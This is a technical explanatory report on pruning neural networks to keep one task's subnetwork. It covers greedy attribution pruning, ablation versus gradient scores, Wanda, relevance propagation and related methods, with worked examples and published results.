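# Greedy attribution pruning for extracting a task-specific subnetwork, and alternatives that may keep more skills

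## What it means to cut one task out of a trained network

Pruning is the deletion of parts of a neural network after training. Engineers have done this since the late 1980s, mostly to make networks smaller. A more ambitious use is to start with a large general model, such as a language model that can write code, translate and answer history questions, and try to keep only one of those abilities in a smaller network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a simple method called greedy pruning. They scored each part of the network by how much performance on the target task depends on it, then deleted parts from the lowest score upward, without considering the effects of deleting parts in combination. The method shrank networks well but was much less reliable at removing unwanted abilities. They wrote that they could not rule out better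 results from more sophisticated pruning.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), trained a network with four binary inputs, A to D, two hidden neurons and one output. The output should turn on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. The second case is the only exception to the rule set by the first.

A neuron multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight. It adds the results and one more number, the bias, then passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function. A neuron with inputs x₁ to x₄ outputs φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b), where φ is the activation function. A common choice of φ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

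If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, the following weights solve the problem, though they are tidier than the ones training would find. The first neuron has weights of 1 on A and B, weights of 0 on C and D, and a bias of −1.5, so its sum is positive only when A and B are both on. The second neuron has a weight of −1 on all four inputs and a bias of 0.5, so its sum is positive only when every input is off. The output neuron comes on when either sum is positive. Mozer and Smolensky found that training arrives at the same split, with one neuron for the rule and one for the exception.

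Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. Their weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers with one row per neuron. In this example, the matrix has two rows of four weights. Modern networks stack many layers, each with thousands of neurons.

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*). The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on a new batch of examples. For a language model, the loss usually measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta that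 Michaud and colleagues pruned, has a loss of about 1.3 on Python code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 27% for the correct token.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons like the two above. The attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a query, along with a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The head then outputs a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely.

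The other addition is the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that passes through the whole stack. Every attention and MLP layer reads its input from this stream and adds its result back in, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the rest of the stream still reaches later layers when one head or neuron is removed. Even an entire layer can be removed, though *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), a guide to running networks on specialised chips, restricts this to networks with such a bypass, since in others a missing layer would cut off the signal.

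### Single weights or whole components

The rule-and-exception network has 13 adjustable numbers: eight weights into the two middle neurons, two weights out of them, and three biases. Deleting the exception neuron removes six of these: its four incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight. The matrix of weights into the middle neurons shrinks from two rows to one. The remaining network is smaller but otherwise ordinary, so it will run faster than the old one on any computer.

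Setting six scattered weights to zero instead reduces the number of nonzero weights by the same amount, but the matrices keep their shape and the computer still multiplies by the zeros. To save memory or computation, it has to store the positions of the surviving weights and use special software to skip the zeros.

Structured pruning removes whole components, while unstructured pruning removes individual weights. In this report, a component is any part that can be removed as a unit: a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights, an attention head, or one dimension of the residual stream together with every weight that reads from it or writes to it. Sparsity is the fraction of components (or of weights) that pruning has removed.

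According to Tasou and colleagues, unstructured pruning, which leaves zeros scattered through the weights, can compress a network much further at the same accuracy than removing whole components, which often loses more accuracy than engineers will accept. But it is hard to make the pruned network run faster. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with about half their weights at zero. At that level, the record of positions can take up as much memory as the weights themselves, and on recent Nvidia chips every earlier program for such matrices ran slower than plain multiplication of the unpruned ones. The paper's program is the first to run faster, and it needed a custom three-layer storage format.

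More zeros would make the skipping worthwhile, but many more would badly damage a language model's predictions. Lu and colleagues report that, with the better of two standard pruning methods, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of a seven-billion-weight Llama model rises from 5.47 to 6.88 at 50% sparsity and to 68.8 at 70%. The gain in speed appears at about the sparsity where the model is no longer much use. At 70%, *Celty* (2026), a proposal for faster sparse computation, reports a speedup of just 1.3 times on a typical layer for one of the earlier programs.

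Removing whole components is therefore the practical choice for anyone who wants a small model that runs as is. But this method is coarse, because a neuron that contributes to many tasks must be either kept or removed entirely.

### Why anyone wants a narrow model

The best systems at mathematics or coding today are general ones, and Michaud and colleagues see two kinds of drawback in that. One is cost, since a coding assistant built on a general model contains a great deal of knowledge, such as facts about home cooking, that its users never need but still pay to run.

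The other is safety, for which they give several arguments of unequal strength. A narrow model may lack dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for making biological or chemical weapons. Researchers may also find it easier to understand its internal workings or to prove things about it. More speculatively (they say "more imaginatively"), a system needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world, so humans might be less likely to lose control in a world of many narrow tools than in one with a few general agents.

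*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, supports that last argument. It describes risk as generally rising with autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither general nor autonomous, so it is easy to control. This support is not fully independent, since Tegmark sits on the steering committee.

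Training a small network on only the narrow task from the start, instead of pruning a larger one, can fail badly. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial task built from strings of bits, in which some bits act as switches. Each switch points to its own set of other bits, and the network must output whether the number of ones in that set is odd or even. When several switches are on, the network must count the ones across all their sets together. Four switches with four bits each make a combined task of 16 bits, and none of 40 networks trained on it alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four single-switch tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. Learning the easier tasks apparently helped the networks learn the combined one.

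It is unclear how far this carries over to real tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad corpus of text. But where a narrow skill does depend on broad training, the only way to get a small specialist network is to train a large general one and then remove parts of it.

### Keeping a skill and losing the rest

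"Narrowing" a model can mean making it much smaller while keeping the target task, the thing the small network must still do, or it can mean removing the unwanted skills, the things the original could do and the small network should not. Keeping the target task at a smaller size is ordinary compression, and removing skills is trivial if nothing has to be kept, since deleting the whole network would do it. Doing both is difficult. Removing most of a network's neurons doesn't necessarily remove most of its skills, though people often assume it does.

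In the toy network from 1988, a single cut can keep the target task and remove the unwanted skill, because training happened to put the two in separate neurons. If the rule is the target task and the exception is the unwanted skill, deleting the exception neuron leaves a network that gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right and fails only on the exception.

Michaud and colleagues tried the same thing on their switch task, with less clear results. They trained networks on two families of skills, one using switches 0, 1 and 2 and the other using switches 3, 4 and 5, with three bits per switch. The combined task of the first family was the target, and that of the second was the unwanted skill. They measured how much the loss on the target changed when they set each neuron to zero, deleted neurons in order from the smallest change upward, and then trained the pruned network for 1,000 more steps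 to recover performance. After this retraining, the networks could again do the target task at sparsities where pruning had broken it. But even when they pruned as much as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the target task, a short period of training on the unwanted task often partly restored that skill too. A thousand steps are too few to learn such a task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived. The result varied considerably with the random starting point of training, and some networks did lose the unwanted skill.

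The size of a pruned network is a poor guide to what it has lost. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a training method for models with many "experts", blocks of neurons that each process only some of the tokens. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts. Deleting those experts lowered scores on a test of weapons-related knowledge by 11 to 39 percentage points, even after further training of the whole model. Deleting the same amount of structure elsewhere did not remove the knowledge.

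Which goal matters depends on why someone wants a narrow model. A company that wants a Python model that is cheap to run has little reason to care whether it can still produce recipes. Someone who wants a model that cannot help with a pathogen needs evidence from questions about the pathogen, which a good Python score does not provide. Inspection falls in between, because a smaller network has fewer parts to explain, but any parts left over from other tasks still need explaining.

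The evidence is similarly lopsided. After the switch task, Michaud and colleagues pruned networks for handwritten digits and then Llama-3.2-1B, but they tested the pruned networks only on the target tasks, even digits and Python respectively. They acknowledge this limitation. Their language-model results are therefore evidence about compression, but they don't show what else the pruned model could still do.

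Machine unlearning aims at the second goal directly, mostly by training the model further to suppress a skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it makes models substantially safer but sacrifices some legitimate uses of the same knowledge, and that it is hard to do robustly. The Singapore document reports that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

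There may be no method that fully achieves both goals. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate, task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to extract one, but if the generality comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as the general one may be very hard to get.

### From skeletonization to language models

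Early pruning methods were used on networks that each did one task, so there were no unwanted skills to remove. Mozer and Smolensky wanted networks that learned faster, performed better on new examples, and could be read by people as rules. They thought a simple network that is right 95% of the time might sometimes be preferable to a complicated one that is always right. They trained the network, estimated each unit's relevance (how much the error would grow without it), removed the least relevant unit, and repeated. In one test, the network had to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features, of which two are enough. The procedure found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would succeed about 9.5% of the time.

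A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), applied the idea to single weights in a network with a practical task, reading handwritten zip codes. They deleted about 1,500 of its 2,578 adjustable parameters, and after retraining its performance was almost the same. Deleting parameters at random did so much harm that the curve would not fit on the same graph. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1992), refined the calculation and pruned a network down to 1,560 weights. They compared it with NETtalk, an earlier network that learned to pronounce English text and used 18,000 weights.

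With multi-task language models, pruning for one task could mean leaving others behind. In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) took T5-base, a Google model that handles many language tasks, and pruned it separately for each of six, including judging the sentiment of a sentence. They did no retraining and needed only ten examples to score the neurons. The pruned models still performed well on a related kind of text that was not used in the scoring. This is good for compression, but it matters for the second goal because it shows that pruning for a task can preserve abilities beyond the examples that defined it.

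Most pruning of language models still doesn't target a particular task. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, argue that the usual methods preserve fluency but neglect specific domains, so they mix general and task-specific examples when scoring. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found that in models already specialised for mathematics or code, removing the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task made performance collapse completely.

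The modern method most like skeletonization is probably GISP, described in *From Local to Global* (2025). It removes attention heads and MLP neurons from a language model a few at a time. It scores them using first derivatives of the loss, as Mozer and Smolensky did in 1988, and that loss can be measured on whatever task the user cares about.

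## How each component is scored

Greedy pruning needs one score per component, and Michaud and colleagues use two versions. The ablation score, which they used in their switch task, is the change in average loss when they set the component to zero. The attribution score estimates that change from the gradient, without removing anything. It takes far less compute, but for some kinds of component it is almost unrelated to the actual change in loss.

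### Two formulas

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and biases, and g for the ones that belong to a single component. Let θ* be the same network with everything in g set to zero, and let L be the loss averaged over the examples of the target task. Then:

ablation score = |L(θ*) − L(θ)|

Ablating components one at a time requires a separate run through the examples for each one. Le Cun and colleagues ruled this out as too laborious in 1989, even for their small zip-code network. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 1,024 Python documents for scoring. Ablating each neuron separately on that sample would have meant processing a document about 134 million times.

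The shortcut is a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value near some point from its slope and curvature at that point. If each weight θᵢ changes by an amount δᵢ, the new loss is

L(θ + δ) = L(θ) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) δᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ + …

Here ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i, and hᵢⱼ is a second derivative: how fast that slope changes as weight j changes. Setting a component to zero means δᵢ = −θᵢ for every weight in g and δᵢ = 0 for all the others. Dropping everything after the first-order term leaves an estimate of the change in loss, and its absolute value is the attribution score:

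attribution score = |Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)(−θᵢ)|, summed over the weights in g

So the method multiplies each weight by its slope and adds up the results for each component. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find the gradient, gives every slope in the network. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as running the network forward, so scoring all 131,072 neurons this way takes about as much computing as ablating three of them.

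### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but deleting a component is usually a large change. Suppose two components produce the numbers a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 2, and the network's output is their sum. The loss is half the squared error, ½(output − target)², so its slope with respect to a₁ is the output minus the target.

If the target is 3, the output of 4 is too high by 1 and the loss is ½. Removing a₁ lowers the output to 2, which is too low by 1, so the loss is still ½ and the ablation score is 0. The attribution score is 2, because the slope of the loss at the original output is 1 and removing a₁ lowers the output by 2. This score is the absolute value of a predicted change of −2, which would take the loss from ½ to −1½, but a squared error cannot be negative.

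If the target is 4, the network's output is exactly right, so the slope and the attribution score are both 0. But removing a₁ raises the loss from 0 to 2. This is the more worrying mistake for pruning, because components with a score of 0 are among the first removed.

| Target | Actual change in loss | First-order term | Second-order term | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
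| 4 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Adding the second-order term fixes both cases. The curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere, so the term is ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 regardless of the target. The correction is exact only because the loss is quadratic.

Optimal Brain Damage (1989) is based on this idea. Le Cun and colleagues reasoned that a fully trained network is at a minimum of its loss, where all the slopes are zero, as with target 4. They therefore dropped the first-order term and scored each weight u by h·u²/2, where h is the curvature for that weight. This formula gives 2 for both targets, which is correct for target 4 but wrong for target 3, where the network is not at a minimum.

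A full table of second derivatives for the network in Optimal Brain Damage would have had about 6.5 million entries. Optimal Brain Damage computes only the entries that pair each weight with itself, which takes about as much work as computing the gradient. Three years later, Hassibi and Stork used the whole table and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. The extra entries describe how weights interact when several are removed at once, which the next section discusses.

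Michaud and colleagues note that their attribution score, unlike these early methods, is only first-order. This is somewhat justified when the task is narrow. Llama was trained on a broad mixture of text, so its loss on Python alone need not be at a minimum, and the slopes of the loss on Python documents can be informative.

### Weights or activations

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived a similar first-order score for image networks, but from activations (the outputs of components) instead of weights. If a neuron's output is a, its score is the absolute value of a × ∂L/∂a. Their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute, though they say a better implementation might be only 50% slower.

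Setting a neuron's output to zero does the same thing to the network as setting all its weights to zero. The two estimates nevertheless differ, by a factor of exactly two for a ReLU neuron (the common kind that outputs zero whenever its sum is negative). Raising all of the incoming weights and the bias by 1% raises the neuron's output by 1%. Raising all of the outgoing weights by 1% has the same effect on the rest of the network. Each set therefore contributes a × ∂L/∂a to the sum, and the effect of silencing the neuron enters twice:

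attribution score = 2 × |mean of a × ∂L/∂a|

Since every ReLU neuron gets the same doubling, the weight version and the activation version rank neurons identically.

That need not hold in Llama, whose MLP neurons have two sets of incoming weights. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes how one set acts as a gate. It produces a sum z, which passes through the SiLU activation function and then multiplies the sum from the other set. SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), where σ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1.

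The outgoing weights and the ungated incoming weights still contribute a × ∂L/∂a each. The gate's weights contribute a different amount, because raising z by 1% doesn't raise SiLU(z) by 1%. The total multiplier is 3 + z(1 − σ(z)) instead of the constant 2. It is close to 3 when z is large and positive, about 1.2 when z is −2, and about −0.9 when z is −4 (though the gate is then nearly shut, so this has little effect on the score). Because the multiplier varies from token to token, two neurons with the same activation score can get different weight scores, and the rankings can differ.

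### How well the two scores agree in real models

Michaud and colleagues checked the estimate by ablating components of Llama-3.2-1B on one batch of Python documents. The correlation between the logarithms of the ablation and attribution scores was 0.80 for MLP neurons and 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream.

Taking logarithms makes the comparison about relative size, so a constant factor such as the doubling above makes no difference. A correlation of 0.80 is good enough for a rough ranking, although it leaves about a third of the variation in the log scores unexplained. A correlation of 0.05 is practically none. Noise from using a single batch is unlikely to fully explain such a low correlation, since the correlation for neurons was much higher under the same conditions. Michaud and colleagues removed at least half of the residual dimensions from every pruned Llama model that they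 compared with other ways of making small models. Judged by the ablation score, their choice of which dimensions to remove was close to arbitrary.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeats an explanation from its co-author, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, for why the residual stream is so much worse. The stream contains large values, and a normalisation step follows. Before each layer reads the stream, the model divides every number in it by the stream's typical size (the root mean square). For a stream of three numbers, 10, 1 and 1, the typical size is 5.8. Setting the 10 to zero lowers it to 0.8, so the other two numbers are about seven times larger when they reach the next layer. A straight-line estimate from the gradient, calculated while the 10 is still there, predicts that they will only double.

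Agreement can also be poor in models other than Llama. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) studied patching, in which researchers replace an activation with its value from a different prompt instead of with zero. They used the gradient to estimate the effect of patching each connection between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In the outlying cases that they examined, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient's straight-line estimate from the starting point was too large. Double counting of weights can't be the reason, since the estimates were based on activations.

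The ranking was still useful. Syed and colleagues kept the connections with the highest estimates and compared them with circuits (the parts of a network that carry out one task) that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, the estimates matched those circuits better than did ACDC, an established method that takes more compute because it measures each effect by patching. Using the estimates for a first cut and ACDC on what was left gave the best results. Someone pruning for a task could likewise use estimates for a first round and run true ablations only on the components that remain.

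They also describe a loss for which the estimate fails completely, the divergence between the pruned model's predictions and the original's. Before any pruning, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all its slopes are zero, as in the target-4 case, and every component in the network gets a score of 0.

The ablation score also depends on the data sample used to compute it, but this seems to matter little with enough data. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a correlation of 95.67% between ablation scores computed on training data and those computed on test data.

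### When removing a component helps

Deleting a component sometimes lowers the loss. Michaud and colleagues take the absolute value, so a component whose removal would lower the loss by 0.1 gets the same score as one whose removal would raise it by 0.1. Greedy pruning keeps both and starts by removing the components that don't affect the loss.

Molchanov and colleagues found that scoring components by absolute changes led to more accurate pruned networks than scoring them by signed changes. They wanted to preserve the network's behaviour, so a large change in either direction was undesirable. The case for absolute changes is weaker when the goal is to remove other skills, because a component that makes Python predictions worse may well serve some other task, and using the absolute value makes it less likely to be pruned.

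The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. Michaud and colleagues average over examples and then take the absolute value, while Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average. Suppose the network outputs 4 on two examples, one with target 3 and one with target 5. The slopes are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the first method scores a₁ at 0. The second method gives 2 for each example, so it scores a₁ at 2. Removing a₁ leaves the loss unchanged on the first example and raises it by 4 on the second, an average increase of 2.

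The exact match is a coincidence, but after training, positive and negative slopes do cancel on average. Their spread remains, and Molchanov and colleagues found it more informative than the average. A score that averages first could therefore make a component look useless when it matters a great deal to individual examples.

### Wanda, the usual baseline

Most research on pruning language models uses simpler scores with no gradient in them. The simplest is the size of each weight. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, improved on it with a method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input:

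Wanda score = |weight| × norm of the input

The norm is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on an input with norm 0.5 scores 0.5, so Wanda removes the larger weight. Such cases are common because language models above roughly six billion parameters develop a few features about 100 times larger than the rest.

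Wanda needs only one forward pass over the sample to score the weights. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with pruning by weight size alone, and to 54.2% with Wanda. SparseGPT, which requires more computation and also adjusts the surviving weights, got 54.9%. With the 65-billion-parameter model, Wanda lowered the average only from 67.0% to 66.7%.

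Wanda has two weaknesses for extracting a single task, though. First, its score doesn't include a loss. Sun and colleagues liken it to applying Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron separately, which aims to preserve the neuron's output whether or not that output matters for the task. Second, Wanda compares a weight only with the others feeding the same neuron and removes the same share of weights from every neuron, so it doesn't select which neurons to remove. It is a strong baseline for pruning individual weights, which is a different problem from choosing components.

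### Relevance propagation

Another way to improve on the gradient is to change how it passes backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and divides it among the components that produced it, layer by layer. Each neuron shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

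relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the input, wᵢⱼ its weight, zⱼ the neuron's sum and Rⱼ the neuron's relevance. If a sum of 4 consists of contributions of 3 and 1, and the neuron's relevance is 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. (A tiny constant added to zⱼ prevents division by zero when contributions cancel.)

In a purely linear network, this score would equal activation times gradient. It differs in other networks because special rules treat part of the calculation at nonlinear steps as fixed. For example, they treat the divisor in a normalisation step as a constant.

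Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues used relevance to prune single weights. For general compression, the extra computation brought little benefit. At 50% sparsity, Wanda had higher average accuracy on all three models they tried, for example 57.1% against 55.2% on Llama-3-8B. Relevance scores were also unstable with little data. On TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, relevance beat Wanda only when it used many more text samples, with a perplexity of 11.35 from 8,192 samples against 11.52 from 128 for Wanda. Scoring each sample took about five seconds and around 60 gigabytes of memory, compared with one second and 5 gigabytes for Wanda.

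The order reversed on a single task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence. For example, "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a book to" continues with "Anna". In OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, relevance scores let the researchers remove more weights or whole MLP neurons than Wanda or plain gradients did before performance suffered. No score worked well for whole attention heads, which the researchers attributed to the heads all working together on this task. This is one small model and one artificial task, but it is closer to extracting a skill than the compression results are.

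Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same rules in the patching estimate, called the result relevance patching, and tested it on 100 sentence pairs for a similar task. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured patching effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Other gains were smaller. For the residual stream of Gemma2-2B, the correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.769. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, it rose from 0.230 to 0.549 for the residual stream and from 0.471 to 0.622 for MLP layers.

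Qwen2 and Gemma 2, like Llama, have gated neurons, in which a gate multiplies another signal. The ordinary gradient method attributes the full product to each of the two factors, while relevance patching attributes half to each.

These results suggest that the poor agreement in the residual stream is partly fixable, but they do not show that the 0.05 would improve. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the stream's dimensions, whereas Michaud and colleagues needed to tell the dimensions apart. Rezaei Jafari's team also swapped activations between similar sentences, which is a gentler change than setting a component to zero.

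An older remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the component's current value and its removal. In the worked example with target 3, the slope runs from 1 to −1 as a₁ shrinks from 2 to 0. The average is 0, so the estimated change is 0, which is correct. With target 4, the slope runs from 0 to −2 and averages −1. Multiplying that by the change of −2 in a₁ gives the correct rise of 2. The drawback is that the method needs repeated passes through the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared integrated gradients, using ten steps, with relevance patching on subject–verb agreement in a small model. Relevance patching found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well without the repeated passes.

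### Measuring attention heads directly

Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 attention heads, few enough to ablate one by one. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning, silences each head in turn on 384 problems in arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and science, and records the rise in loss. They split the problems into three groups and take the median of the three results, because silencing a head occasionally causes a huge jump in loss on a few problems. They keep the sign of the change, so a head whose removal lowers the loss ranks at the bottom.

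The method then converts these scores to factors between 1 and 10 and multiplies the size of each weight by the factor for its head. MLP weights have no head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer. Finally, the method deletes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model but leaves the heads in place.

Sheth and colleagues compared the method with Wanda on two models and three benchmarks. At 10% and 20% sparsity, the method scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, but most of the clear gains were on Llama-3. At 20% sparsity, Llama-3 scored 70.8% with the method and 43.9% with Wanda on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 65.4% with the method and 72.1% with Wanda. On Mistral-7B, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other at both sparsity levels.

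At 50% sparsity, the new method still beat Wanda on all three Mistral benchmarks, but Llama-3's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 428, compared with 56 under Wanda and 6 without pruning. Sheth and colleagues blame the crude treatment of the MLP layers, where an average over attention heads poorly reflects which weights matter.

Even the gains at low sparsity should be read with some caution. Wanda's GSM8K score on Llama-3 was higher at 20% sparsity than at 10%, and Mistral scored higher on ARC-Challenge at 50% than at 10% under both methods. The evaluation checks only a final line in a fixed format, so some of these swings may reflect how the model wrote its answer rather than whether it could reason. The Wanda baseline may also have been weak. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues used Wanda to prune the base version of the same Llama model to 50% sparsity, with general web text as the sample,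 and got a perplexity of 9.9, while Sheth and colleagues got 56.

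## How greedy removal works, and why a ranking can pick the wrong set

Once every component has a score, greedy pruning is mostly a matter of sorting. The procedure that Michaud and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Choose examples of the target task, such as a sample of Python documents.
2. Score every component on those examples, using ablation scores where that is affordable and attribution scores otherwise.
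3. Sort the components by score.
4. Remove components from the lowest score upward until the network reaches the chosen sparsity.
5. Measure the smaller network's loss or accuracy on the task.

Recovery training usually follows, and the next section covers it.

Greedy pruning is attractive because it takes little computation. There are about 2.7 million ways to remove half of a layer of 24 neurons, and greedy pruning picks one of them using only 24 scores. Its pick is the best one if the damage from removing a set of components equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In real networks it often doesn't, and then the ranking can pick a bad set.

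### Choices within the procedure

How well the pruned model performs depends heavily on the examples used to score its components. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, scored the attention heads and MLP neurons of a Llama model on either 32 grade-school arithmetic problems or 32 passages from books. The full model solved 72.3% of a set of arithmetic problems. After pruning to 20% sparsity without retraining, it solved 63.0% if the scores came from arithmetic and 7.7% if they came from books. At 50% sparsity, the figures were 19.6% and 1.5%.

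However, scoring on arithmetic did not reduce the model's other knowledge more than scoring on books did. At 20% sparsity, its average on general-knowledge and science questions fell from 54.5% to 45.3% with arithmetic scores and to 43.1% with book scores.

Another choice is whether to rank all the components together or each layer separately. Michaud and colleagues rank everything in one list, while Yang and colleagues rank within each layer and remove the same share from each. Suppose one layer's neurons score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's score 10, 20, 30 and 40. At 50% sparsity, ranking all the neurons together removes the whole first layer, while ranking each layer separately removes the neurons scoring 1, 2, 10 and 20.

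Ranking all layers in a single list is better if scores are comparable across layers. Salim and colleagues rank within each layer because the typical size of a score varies systematically with depth. But removing an equal share from every layer can be wasteful. Yang and colleagues found that they could prune some layers completely and still preserve performance on a task, and they left using different rates for different layers to future work.

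Finally, pruning can be one-shot or iterative. One-shot pruning scores the network once and makes the whole cut. Iterative pruning removes a few components, rescores the rest and repeats. Rescoring takes little compute with attribution scores but a lot with ablation scores. With ablation, halving the 131,072 MLP neurons of Llama-3.2-1B in 100 rounds would take about ten million separate ablations.

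Pruning in rounds requires deciding how much to remove each time. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared removing the same number of parts each round with removing a fixed share of what remains. To get from 1,000 neurons to 512 in three rounds, the first schedule removes about 163 each time, while the second removes 200, 160 and 128. The fixed-share schedule was better in most cases. In the paper's tests, mainly on image models, one-shot pruning did better for convolutional networks (a standard design for images) at low sparsity, and iterative pruning did better for transformers and at high sparsity.

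They retrained the network after every cut, though, so the benefit of iterative pruning may come partly from the retraining. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) describes a method that recalculates the scores after each small cut without changing the surviving weights. Later cuts therefore don't rely on scores computed before earlier cuts changed the network.

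### What greedy pruning achieves without retraining

Michaud and colleagues report that when they remove MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B and do nothing else, the loss on Python rises quickly even at low sparsity. Accuracy on their switch task also tends to fall quickly. They point out that nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to be easy to prune.

Yang and colleagues had better results with a version of T5-base already fine-tuned on all six of their tasks. They scored each neuron by its output times the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. In most cases, pruning by this score preserved accuracy better than removing neurons at random or removing the least active ones. Removing the least active neurons was hardly better than removing neurons at random, so how strongly a neuron fires on a task is a poor guide to whether it is needed for that task.

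Two of their other results suggest that the ranking is rough. As a control, they computed scores for randomly chosen words instead of the correct answer, and these scores sometimes worked about as well. They also pruned the decoder (the half of T5 that writes the answer) for QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Scores from a related dataset, RTE, preserved performance on QNLI better than scores from QNLI itself.

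A model has few enough layers that the effect of removing each one can be measured directly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) ranked the layers of LLaMA-3-8B by how much accuracy on a task fell without each one. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the model kept over 75% accuracy with 22% of its layers removed. The rankings depended heavily on the task. Removing one layer of Mistral raised accuracy on a mathematics dataset by about 25% and lowered it on a coding dataset by about 6%.

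*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2025) cuts GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, down to standalone models for three tasks without retraining. The components it removes are large, either single attention heads or entire MLP layers. The method tries removing each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, rather than sorting them. It makes a removal permanent if the predictions drift further from the original model's by less than a set threshold. Each removal is therefore tested in the network left by earlier removals.

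| Task | Only heads removable | Heads and MLP layers removable |
|---|---|---|
| Third letter of an acronym | 33% smaller, 99.9% accurate | 64% smaller, 78.6% accurate |
| Name of the recipient | 29% smaller, 100% accurate | 72% smaller, 96.5% accurate |
| A year later than the one given | 33% smaller, 100% accurate | 83% smaller, 99.8% accurate |

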